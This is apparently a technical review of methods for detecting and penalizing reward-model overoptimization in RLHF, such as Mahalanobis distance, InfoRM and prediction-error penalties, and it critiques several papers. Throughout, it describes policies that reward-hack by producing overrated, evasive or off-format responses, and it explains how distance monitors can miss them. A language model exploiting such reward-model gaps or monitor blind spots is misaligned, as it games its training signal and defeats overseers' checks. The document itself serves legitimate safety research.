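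A covariance matrix is symmetric, so a file needs only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it, which is why the second row is half the size of the full matrix. The developer can compute the covariance matrix in one pass over the data by keeping three running totals: the number of responses, the sum of their vectors and the sum of the products zzᵀ. A developer who trained on several sources could compute these totals separately for each source and then add them.

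With the mean and covariance, a user can compute the Mahalanobis distance of any response exactly as the developer would. These statistics are averages over thousands of responses, so they reveal little about any one of them. Individual feature vectors are more sensitive, because someone might be able to reconstruct part of a text from its vector. A publisher who withheld the data for privacy or copyright reasons might therefore be willing to release a covariance matrix but not a nearest-neighbour index.

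The file would also have to specify how to compute the features. Reward models usually compute their score from the last token's features, while some detectors average the features of all the tokens, which gives a different vector. A different chat template or layer would also shift the vectors and make responses similar to the training data look distant.

The matrix M in Zhang and colleagues' penalty is the same size as a covariance matrix, so a publisher could release it too. That would help users of third-party reward models, who often can't build M themselves, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

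### How many responses the covariance needs

A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has millions of entries, and a small sample gives poor estimates of them. With 2,000 responses, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,097 directions. The estimated matrix C then has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

If the sample is only somewhat larger than the number of features, d, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is unreliable. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the N responses used for the estimate always average d, while those of new responses from the same source average d(N + 1)/(N − d − 2).

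| Responses used to estimate C | Average squared distance of those responses | Average squared distance of new responses from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 22,700 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,270 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 4,110 |

Distance is the square root of these figures, so with 5,000 responses, an ordinary new response appears more than twice as far away as the responses used to make the estimate. This error comes entirely from the sample size, so it matters when someone builds a substitute from a few thousand responses, though a developer with millions of pairs can ignore it.

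The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix, for example by adding a small constant λ to every diagonal entry. This makes C invertible for any sample size, but the distance depends on λ. In a direction where the sample shows no variation, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.01/λ to the squared distance. That is 1 if λ is 0.01 and 100 if λ is 0.0001. A larger λ reduces false alarms in poorly estimated directions but also hides real departures there.

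### Setting the threshold

A distance of 70 can't be interpreted without knowing what distances are normal. One way to estimate this is to assume the features are Gaussian, so that the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. With two features, 5% of responses then lie beyond a distance of 2.45 and 1% beyond 3.03. With 64 features, 1% lie beyond 9.7. This calculation uses no data, but real features may have heavier tails than a Gaussian, in which case the 1% threshold flags far more than 1% of responses.

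Another way to set the threshold is to measure the distances of familiar responses and take a high percentile, such as the 99th. These responses should be different from the ones used to estimate the covariance, which will appear closer than new familiar responses would. Setting the threshold therefore requires more familiar data, which a user who received only a mean and covariance doesn't have. A publisher could solve this by including a hundred percentiles of held-out distances in the file, which would add 400 bytes.

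Even if the score is correct, a threshold set at a percentile of substitute data can be too high, because the substitute responses may themselves lie far from the original ones. The user would then fail to flag new responses that resemble the substitutes.

### Evidence from frozen networks

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether the features of ordinary pretrained networks are already good enough for such scores. For each of 59 combinations of a network and a task, 51 with images and 8 with text, they froze the network and fitted each detector to unlabelled familiar inputs. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance, with a constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

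They compared it with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate density score. It trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the feature vectors. This model estimates the gradient of the log-density at a point and how fast the gradient changes there, and the score is

T(z) = ‖gradient‖² / curvature.

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the gradient is −z and the curvature is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d, the squared Mahalanobis distance per feature. Typical responses then have a T close to 1. Much larger values are unusual, and so are much smaller ones, because with many features hardly any responses lie near the mean. ReSCOPED therefore flags any input whose T is rare among familiar inputs, whether high or low. The diffusion model trains in two minutes on one GPU and would occupy about 32 megabytes, so a publisher could release it as easily as a covariance matrix.

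The table shows the text results as AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. In CLINC150 the inputs are requests to a digital assistant, and the unfamiliar ones have purposes outside the known set. In SST the familiar inputs are sentences from film reviews, and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections of text.

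| Network | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks improve, and their results support this. On the hardest image tests, the gap between ReSCOPED and the simpler method fell from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 network to 0.005 with the largest. The results also favour the simpler method, since ReSCOPED was never ahead on a Qwen3 network. Larger networks were not better at everything, but the exception was on SST, where the Mahalanobis distance worked best with BERT, the oldest network in the table.

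These results are encouraging for reward models because many Skywork-Reward-V2 models are built on Qwen3, but none of the tested networks was a reward model. Preference training changes the features and may discard information that would have helped detect unfamiliar inputs. The tests also involved clear differences in topic or source. An overoptimized response usually addresses the question it was asked but does so in a flawed way, which may be harder to detect.

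In these experiments, "familiar" meant similar to the task's own data, which Barkley and colleagues used as the reference set. They did not use the huge body of text that Qwen3 learned from. A high AUROC therefore shows that the distance can separate inputs like the reference set from other inputs, which is possible with any reference set, including a substitute dataset. The AUROC does not show whether the network handles the flagged inputs badly, because that depends on what the network learned during training.

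### Nearer to the data, yet more disputed

*Pessimism's Paradox* measured distance and ensemble disagreement on the same reward models, and the two measures gave opposite results. The experiment used three copies of Qwen3-14B, each trained by direct preference optimization with a different value of β, which controls how strongly training ties the policy to its starting model. Distance was the cosine distance from the centroid of UltraFeedback responses, computed in the features of one ensemble member. The reward models had also trained on these responses.

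| Setting of β | Cosine distance to the centroid | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The most tightly constrained policy wrote responses closer to the training data than the least constrained policy did, but the reward models disagreed more about their scores. The middle setting, β = 1, fell between the two on both measures. Disagreement can increase even as responses get closer to the training data because it also depends on the labels. A response can resemble thousands of training examples and still have a score that depends on a distinction their labels don't settle.

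The evidence for this pattern is weak. With only three settings, a perfect ordering in a given direction happens by chance one time in six. The distance changes by the equivalent of only about one degree, from 34.4° to 33.2°. According to the paper's procedure, the distances were measured before the policies were trained against the reward models, while the disagreement was averaged over that training. The centroid is also rough because it uses only about as many examples as the square root of the training set's size, or around 220 if the set had 80% of UltraFeedback's 62,000 pairs.

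*Pessimism's Paradox* attributes the disagreement to low diversity in the constrained policies' responses. But all three policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), which measures how varied their word choices are. The paper's conclusion also describes the constrained policies as moving away from the reward model's training distribution, which contradicts the distances the paper reports.

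### A reward model built for distance

The features of a standard reward model contain a great deal that has no bearing on preference, and a distance counts all of it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed the reward model to reduce this problem. Their model, called InfoRM, compresses each response into a short latent vector s, typically with 64 to 256 entries, and computes the score from s alone. For each training pair it minimizes

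−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β(K⁺ + K⁻),

where g turns a latent vector into a score. During training, s is a random draw from a Gaussian that the network computes for the response. K measures how far that Gaussian is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. Carrying information about a response makes K larger, so the network gains only by keeping information that helps to predict the label.

The team then measured the Mahalanobis distance in this latent space, using responses from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the reference set instead of the preference data. This is a published case of a substitute reference set that a user can normally produce, because the SFT model is the language model from which reinforcement learning starts, and anyone about to train a policy normally has it.

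To test the distance, the team trained policies and had GPT-4 mark responses as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses lay much further from the SFT responses than normal ones did. In one comparison of distance measures, the Euclidean distances of hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for every kind of response. Only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, which is another reason to be cautious about the cosine distances in *Pessimism's Paradox*.

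GPT-4's criteria describe faults that make a text look unusual. They don't cover invented facts in fluent answers, so the results give little evidence about such errors.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty, training the policy on r − 0.1·D. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy to an unpenalized InfoRM policy on 39.2% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the unpenalized one on 16.3%, with ties on the rest. The penalty helped less on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already removed visible hacking. There, GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy on 28.2% of prompts and the unpenalized one on 24.2%.

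To monitor training, the team measured the share of responses with distances so large that they would occur less than 1% of the time under the chi-squared distribution. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began. The team had first removed outlying SFT responses so that the Gaussian assumption would hold approximately. Removing outliers shrinks the estimated covariance, so more than 1% of ordinary SFT responses may exceed the threshold. This makes the level of the share hard to interpret, though a sudden rise is still informative.

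These results do not carry over directly to most downloaded reward models. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Their earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024), reported the same limitation and warned that its outlier index might not work without the compressed latent space. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models use a plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they count as standard reward models here.

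However, the detector doesn't have to be the model that supplies the reward. In another experiment, a policy was trained against a standard reward model, and InfoRM's latent space was used only to detect outliers. Stopping training when outliers appeared gave better results than penalizing drift from the SFT model. A user could train an InfoRM on public preference pairs and use it to monitor a policy trained against a downloaded reward model. The user would need labels for those pairs, and the monitor might miss weaknesses that only the downloaded model has. In the experiment, both reward models had learned from the same kind of data.

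### When the SFT responses can stand in for the pairs

Miao and colleagues also give an argument for using SFT responses in place of the preference data. For a linear head, the uncertainty depends on the sum of (s⁺ − s⁻)(s⁺ − s⁻)ᵀ over the training pairs, which is H from the last-layer methods without its weights and prior. If the features have zero mean and both responses in every pair are independent draws from the SFT model, the cross terms average out and the sum is about twice the corresponding sum over SFT responses. The factor of two changes only the strength of the penalty, so the two reference sets would be interchangeable.

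The team's own experiments violated the assumption about where the responses come from. The preference pairs came from Anthropic in 2022, and all four language models appeared later, so none could have written the responses. The penalty still worked, which suggests that a reference set can be useful without matching the original, at least in a latent space that leaves out most irrelevant differences.

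The two responses in a pair also may not be independent, because they answer the same prompt. Suppose that in some direction the features have variance v and a correlation of ρ within pairs. The average squared difference is then 2(1 − ρ)v instead of 2v. For ρ = 0.9 it is a tenth as large, so the correct uncertainty in that direction is about 3.2 times the estimate from the SFT responses. ρ is probably high for features that describe the topic and lower for those that describe the quality of the answer. This error matters less when a user compares two responses to the same prompt, because their topic features are similar and largely cancel.

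The Ai2 model suggested for testing last-layer methods would also serve to check this argument, by computing one distance from both reference sets.

### A reference set in the wrong place

As an example of two reference sets that are far apart, suppose the original features have mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1, and the substitute features have mean (6, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The features are uncorrelated within each set.

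| New response | Distance from the original data | Distance from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 |

The response at (6, 0) is a missed detection because it is far from all the reward model's original training data but at the centre of the substitute. The response at (0, 0) is a false alarm because it is as typical of the original data as possible but six units from the substitute's centre.

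These cases are not rare. The error rates below assume that both sets are Gaussian and that the user flags everything beyond 2.45, the nominal 5% threshold.

| Source of the new responses | Share flagged with the original statistics | Share flagged with the substitute statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 5% | 97% |
| Substitute distribution | 92% | 5% |

A user with the correct mean and covariance could still set the wrong threshold. If they used the 95th percentile of the substitute responses' distances from the original data, the threshold would be about 4.0, and the response at (6, 0) would pass because its distance is 3.

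When a distance score is used as a penalty, missing an overrated response is usually worse than wrongly penalizing an accurately scored one, because optimization favors the overrated responses that the penalty misses. Suppose best-of-n sampling chooses among 1,000 responses, and the reward model overrates ten of them so strongly that they have the ten highest scores. If the distance score misses those ten, the procedure always returns one of them. If it catches them but wrongly penalizes ten of the other 990 at random, the chance that the best remaining response is penalized is only about 1%, and the next best may be nearly as good.

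False alarms that affect every response to a prompt equally do not change the ranking, but they do harm if the user drops every flagged response. With the substitute in the example, the user would drop nearly every response that the reward model can score reliably.

When both errors occur together, using the penalty can be worse than using none. Suppose the response at (6, 0) scores 4 and the better-supported response at (0, 0) scores 5. The response at (0, 0) ranks higher on raw scores, and it still ranks higher, by 5 to 1, after subtracting the original distances. Subtracting the substitute distances gives 4 for the response at (6, 0) and −1 for the one at (0, 0), so the less-supported response ranks higher.

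Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a distance penalty rewards any movement toward the reference mean. With the original statistics, the penalty moves the policy back toward text like the training data, but with the substitute it moves the policy from (0, 0) toward (6, 0), where the reward model's scores have little support. The measured distance falls throughout this movement, so a user monitoring it would think the policy was becoming safer.

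## A substitute made from the policy's own responses

Anyone who ranks a language model's responses can sample more of them to use as a substitute dataset, without annotators or help from the reward model's publisher. Miao and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis distance to such samples, but it worked only in the latent space of a specially built reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a policy's responses with an ordinary released reward model and replaced the fixed distance formula with a trained network.

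### Prediction error as a penalty

The method, which they call caution, has four steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and take its hidden state at one layer as the target, T(x, y). The main experiments use layer 10.
2. Sample responses from the policy to a set of prompts.
3. Train a second network, the predictor P, to reproduce the target on those responses by minimizing the average of ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
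4. For each new response, compute the error that remains, α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², and rank responses by r(x, y) − λα(x, y).

The predictor should match the target closely on responses like those it trained on and poorly on others. If the target is (3, 1) and the predictor returns (2.9, 1.2), the squared error is 0.05. If it returns (1, 0), the squared error is 5.

Yu and colleagues first rescale the rewards and the errors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, using a separate set of responses. After rescaling, an average response has a penalty of zero, even if the reward model is unreliable on everything the policy writes. This doesn't affect how responses are ranked, but the rescaled error can't be used to detect that the reward model is unreliable overall.

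The λ in the reported results also differs from the λ in the formula. In the results, λ = 1 means that only the penalty is used, and Yu and colleagues label λ = 0.8 in their plots as 0.8 parts penalty to 0.2 parts reward, which corresponds to λ = 4 in the formula. Their appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main GSM8K results match 0.8.

The method requires little compute. The predictor trains for five passes over at most 5,000 responses on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ranking then adds about as much compute as calculating the rewards, partly because the reward model already produces the target features when it calculates its score.

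### Where the method comes from

The idea comes from reinforcement learning in video games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to explore games with rare rewards. They gave a network random weights, froze it, and trained a predictor to copy its output on the screens the agent had already seen. The agent earned a bonus wherever the predictor did badly, because a large error suggested a new screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, one such game, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus, so a large error lowers a response's score.

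Burda and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples of that digit rose, so it roughly measured how often the predictor had seen similar images.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor that can't represent the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty. Using a fixed random network with the predictor's architecture as the target removes the second and third. Caution also uses a fixed target, but its predictor is simpler than the target and may be unable to represent it. A response may therefore get a large error because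 its features are hard to reproduce, even if the predictor trained on many similar responses.

Burda and colleagues also give the error a Bayesian interpretation. A random function f* is drawn from a prior, and f is trained so that f + f* is close to zero on the training inputs. Over many draws, the spread of the sums at a new input approximates the uncertainty that remains after learning a function whose labels are all zero. The predictor's error estimates that spread. Because every label is zero, preference labels don't affect the result, so the error, like a distance score, can't reflect doubt that comes from them. The interpretation also requires the target to be a random draw from the prior, and a reward model's trained features are not. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) addresses the random-target case.

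Without this interpretation, it is hard to tell what the size of the error means. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the error as an unnormalized distance in a learned space that shrinks at a rate dependent on the details of training. The error has also had mixed results as a penalty. Earlier researchers had found that it didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to how the random network combined its inputs. After changing that, they got results comparable to those of ensembles.

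### What replaces the original training set

Yu and colleagues took prompts from the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, and responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the policy whose answers they wanted to rank. They used no preference labels or correct answers. They describe the policy's responses as an efficient substitute for the reward model's training distribution, and say the "gold standard" would be to reuse the prompts the reward model was trained on.

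Even that gold standard would recover only part of the original inputs, because the policy would still generate the responses, while the reward model was trained on responses from other models and from people.

In this case the two sources probably differ a lot. The reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected human feedback. Yu and colleagues call it "OASST DeBERTa" without naming the exact version, but OpenAssistant's model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists the same four training datasets for all its DeBERTa reward models: answers to questions with web sources, summaries, synthetic instructions, and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these is a mathematics benchmark, and Llama 3.2 didn't exist when OpenAssistant trained the models. A predictor trained on Llama's solutions to word problems therefore learns the features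 of a kind of text that may hardly appear in the reward model's training data.

Yu and colleagues say that the method is fairly robust to the choice of prompts. As evidence, they train the predictor only on GSM8K and test it on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which mostly contains reasoning tasks from other fields. These tests vary the prompts on which the penalty has to work, but they keep the predictor's training prompts fixed and don't compare GSM8K with the gold standard, so they don't show how much the substitution weakens the penalty.

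### Results with up to 512 responses

The policy generated up to 512 responses for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a response with the correct answer. "Peak" is the best result at any number of responses, and "final" is the result at 512.

| Method | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, final | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, final | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, final |
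|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 8 points between its peak and 512 responses, a clear case of overoptimization. Adding the penalty prevented most of the fall. At 512 responses, the combination was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward model alone.

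The 15.5% improvement that Yu and colleagues report is relative and compares the combination's peak with the reward model's final result. They also write that accuracy with the penalty rose steadily with the number of responses, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

The gains depend on having a weak reward model to correct. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, another developer's model card, cites leaderboard results for OpenAssistant's 435-million-parameter DeBERTa model on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The model averaged 32.0 and scored 26.9 on following precise instructions, where guessing would score 25. If Yu and colleagues used this version, their reward model could barely distinguish responses that obeyed a formatting instruction from those that didn't.

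They also ranked GSM8K responses with two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models. These did worse than OpenAssistant's model and also lost accuracy when the number of responses was large. Liu and colleagues had found that the Skywork models improved steadily, but with at most 32 responses per prompt. The published curves show the penalty only with OpenAssistant's model, so whether it would help a Skywork model remains untested.

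### Random targets and other comparisons

To test whether the reward model's features matter, Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with a random network as the target, as in the original method. The reward-only results differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

| λ | Final, reward-model features | Final, random features | Peak, reward-model features | Peak, random features |
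|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 71.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| 1 (penalty only) | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

Random features recovered up to 3.7 points of the final accuracy but never improved the peak. The reward model's features recovered almost 10 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to carry meaning relevant to the task, and the size of the difference supports this.

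The comparison doesn't show whether preference training made the features useful, because it has no target taken from the original DeBERTa. That model had already learned a great deal about language before OpenAssistant trained it on preferences. If a target from it worked equally well, the penalty's benefit wouldn't depend on preference training. The depth of the target layer mattered in a smaller test with 100 problems, where final accuracy was 77% with layer 2 and 84% with layer 10.

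Yu and colleagues also compared caution with three other ways of softening best-of-n. One limits how far the selection can move from the policy's distribution. Another chooses at random, favouring high scores. The third, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draws a random number of candidates before choosing the best. Caution held its accuracy better than all three as the number of responses grew, and combining it with any of them gave about the same stability as caution alone.

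None of these alternatives estimates the reward model's uncertainty. An ensemble or a Mahalanobis distance on the same features would have been a closer test. The Mahalanobis distance needs no training, and the 5,000 responses would have been enough to estimate its covariance with some shrinkage.

### Why the penalty does well without the reward

The penalty alone ignores the reward model's score and picks the response whose features are easiest to predict. On GSM8K it did almost as well as the penalty and reward combined, and on the other two benchmarks it did better. The difference on MATH-500 is under 2 points and could partly be chance. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward lowered the final accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%.

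The penalty also does better than choosing at random. With only one candidate, all three methods return the same response, so the policy's average accuracy on BigBench-Hard can't be much above 17.3%, the highest accuracy the reward model reached. The penalty alone reached 22.1% with 512 candidates, a gain of about 5 points or more. A measure of only the reward model's uncertainty wouldn't be expected to produce that gain, so the error must carry some information about whether a response is right.

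Much of that information is probably about format. The GSM8K prompts included an instruction to end with the answer on a line that begins with four hash marks. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the penalty at least filters those out. In one of their examples, a borrower owes 100 dollars at 2% interest a month and repays it after three months. The reward model favours a long response that treats the rate as annual, arrives at 105 dollars and omits the required line. The penalty favours a response that gives the correct 106 dollars and includes the line. In another example, a wrong and badly formatted response fell from first of 1,000 under the reward model to 996th after the penalty. The wrong responses in these examples also break the format, so the examples can't show that the penalty detects faulty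 reasoning.

The reward model's score of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard supports the same conclusion. Many of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so a guess would often be right. Many of the chosen responses probably contained no usable answer, because they either didn't follow the format or reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing.

Yu and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than its training data, and that the penalty counters this by favoring familiar patterns. The two explanations are compatible, since in both the penalty acts as a second, separate score that favors responses resembling Llama's usual solutions to school mathematics problems.

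A direct test of α as an uncertainty estimate would compare it with the size of the reward model's error, as Gleave and Irving did for ensembles. Accuracy after selection can't replace that test, because a rule that favoured well-formatted answers would raise accuracy too. Comparing the penalty with selectors that use no reward model would also help. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, choose among responses using the policy's own output probabilities. If their method did as well on BigBench-Hard as the penalty alone, the reward model's features would be adding little there.

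### Typical for the policy, unfamiliar to the reward model

The predictor learns only from the policy's responses, so a low error on a response is evidence that the policy often writes responses like it. A low error is also evidence that the reward model was trained on similar responses, but only if its original training set overlaps with the policy's responses.

Suppose a company downloads a reward model trained on plain answers to everyday questions and uses it with a legal assistant. The reward model has two features, how well a response answers the question and how many legal citations it contains. True quality depends only on the first. The original training data contained no citations, so training correctly set the first feature's weight to 1 but left the second's at an arbitrary value, say 2.

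The assistant usually writes evasive responses full of citations, with feature vectors such as (0, 2) or (0, 4). Occasionally it writes a clear answer without citations. The company has to choose between a clear answer at (2, 0) and an evasive one at (0, 3). For simplicity, assume that the target is the feature vector itself and that the predictor is linear, starts at zero and learns only the directions in its training data. The penalty weight is 1.

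| | Clear answer, (2, 0) | Evasive answer, (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2 | 0 |
| Reward-model score | 2 | 6 |
| Error of a predictor trained on the original inputs | 0 | 9 |
| Score minus that error | 2 | −3 |
| Error of a predictor trained on the assistant's usual responses | 4 | 0 |
| Score minus that error | −2 | 6 |

The reward model alone scores the evasive answer 4 points higher than the clear one. The original inputs contain no citations, so a predictor trained on them penalizes the evasive answer, which does, and the clear one scores higher. Nearly all of the assistant's responses contain citations, so a predictor trained on those marks the evasive answer as safe and penalizes the clear one for being unusual. This doubles the margin in favour of the wrong choice.

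The policy's responses are a good substitute when the same policy wrote the responses in the preference pairs, as in the Laplace experiment of Yang and colleagues. This may be the case for a developer who trains a reward model for a single policy, but it usually isn't for someone who downloads one.

Reinforcement learning would add another problem, which the best-of-n experiments avoid because their policy never changes. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, the errors of a predictor trained on its early responses should grow, which is a useful warning. If the user retrains the predictor on the policy's latest responses, the errors fall and the warning disappears, although the reward model has learned nothing new. This was the intended behaviour in the video games, where a room should stop earning a bonus once the agent has visited it often.

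### What the theorem covers

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting. They treat one prompt at a time and represent each response as a vector y with d features. They assume the following:

- The true reward is linear, r*(y) = θ*ᵀy, and depends only on the part of y that lies in a subspace V with k dimensions.
- The reward model is also linear, r̂(y) = θ̂ᵀy. It is exactly right for responses in V, but its weights outside V can be arbitrarily wrong.
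- The policy's responses follow a Gaussian with mean zero, and some of their variation lies outside V. The proof treats the variation inside and outside V as uncorrelated.
- The target is a random linear map, and so is the predictor before training. The predictor then trains on responses that lie entirely in V until it matches the target there.

Training on responses in V can change only how the predictor handles V. Outside V, it keeps its random starting weights, which differ from the target's. If both maps have enough outputs, the prediction error is therefore close to the length of the part of y outside V. The reward model's mistake on a response can't exceed that length times the length of the part of θ̂ outside V. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the prediction error (unsquared in the theorem) therefore turns the score into an approximate lower bound on the true reward.

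Yu and colleagues derive two results from this for a suitable λ. The expected advantage of caution over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The share of the best available reward that caution obtains also approaches 1 as n increases, while the share that best-of-n obtains stays at 1/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the spread that the wrong weights add to the scores, divided by the spread of the true reward. For ρ = 1, that share is 71%. A second version of the theorem replaces the linear maps with two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained.

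The theorem's setting leaves out the problem that the experiments address, which appears on GSM8K as a fall from 79.3% to 71.5%. In that setting, best-of-n obtains a fixed share of a reward that rises with n, so its true reward rises too.

The theorem also assumes a predictor trained on responses in V, where the reward model is right, but the experiment trains its predictor on samples from the policy. In the linear setting, those samples would also vary outside V, so a fully trained predictor would match the target there too. The error would then be zero for every response the policy can write, and caution would choose the same responses as best-of-n.

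In the experiments, the penalty presumably works because a simple network trained on 5,000 responses never matches the target on rare ones. Yu and colleagues' tests of different predictors fit this explanation. Predictors with the target's full architecture had a training error of 0.127 and final accuracy between 78.4% and 80.2%. Simplified predictors had about twice the training error (0.242 to 0.281) but better final accuracy (81.3% to 82.2%). A predictor that fits too well also reproduces the features of unusual responses. How rare a response must be to be penalized therefore depends on the predictor's size and training, not on the reward model's original data.

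Large reward models also violate the other assumptions. Their scores are not linear in the text, and they make systematic errors on familiar responses, such as favouring longer ones. The theorem rules out such errors because it assumes the reward is exactly right in V. It also uses random targets, which did much worse in the experiments. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction and don't claim that it represents real reward models.

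### A comparison with the original data

The four collections behind OpenAssistant's reward models are public, so researchers could measure how much worse the substitute works in this case. They could train three predictors on the same target features: one on the original prompts and responses, one on the original prompts with Llama's responses (the gold standard), and one on GSM8K prompts with Llama's responses. They could then check which predictor's error best matches the reward model's mistakes, both on GSM8K and on held-out pairs from the original collections.

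The predictor trained on the original data might do worst on GSM8K, because the reward model's training included so little mathematics that the predictor could rate every solution about equally unfamiliar. The ranking of the solutions would then stay the same. In that case, the policy's own responses would be the more useful reference set for choosing an answer, but only the original data could show that the reward model had little basis for scoring any of the solutions.
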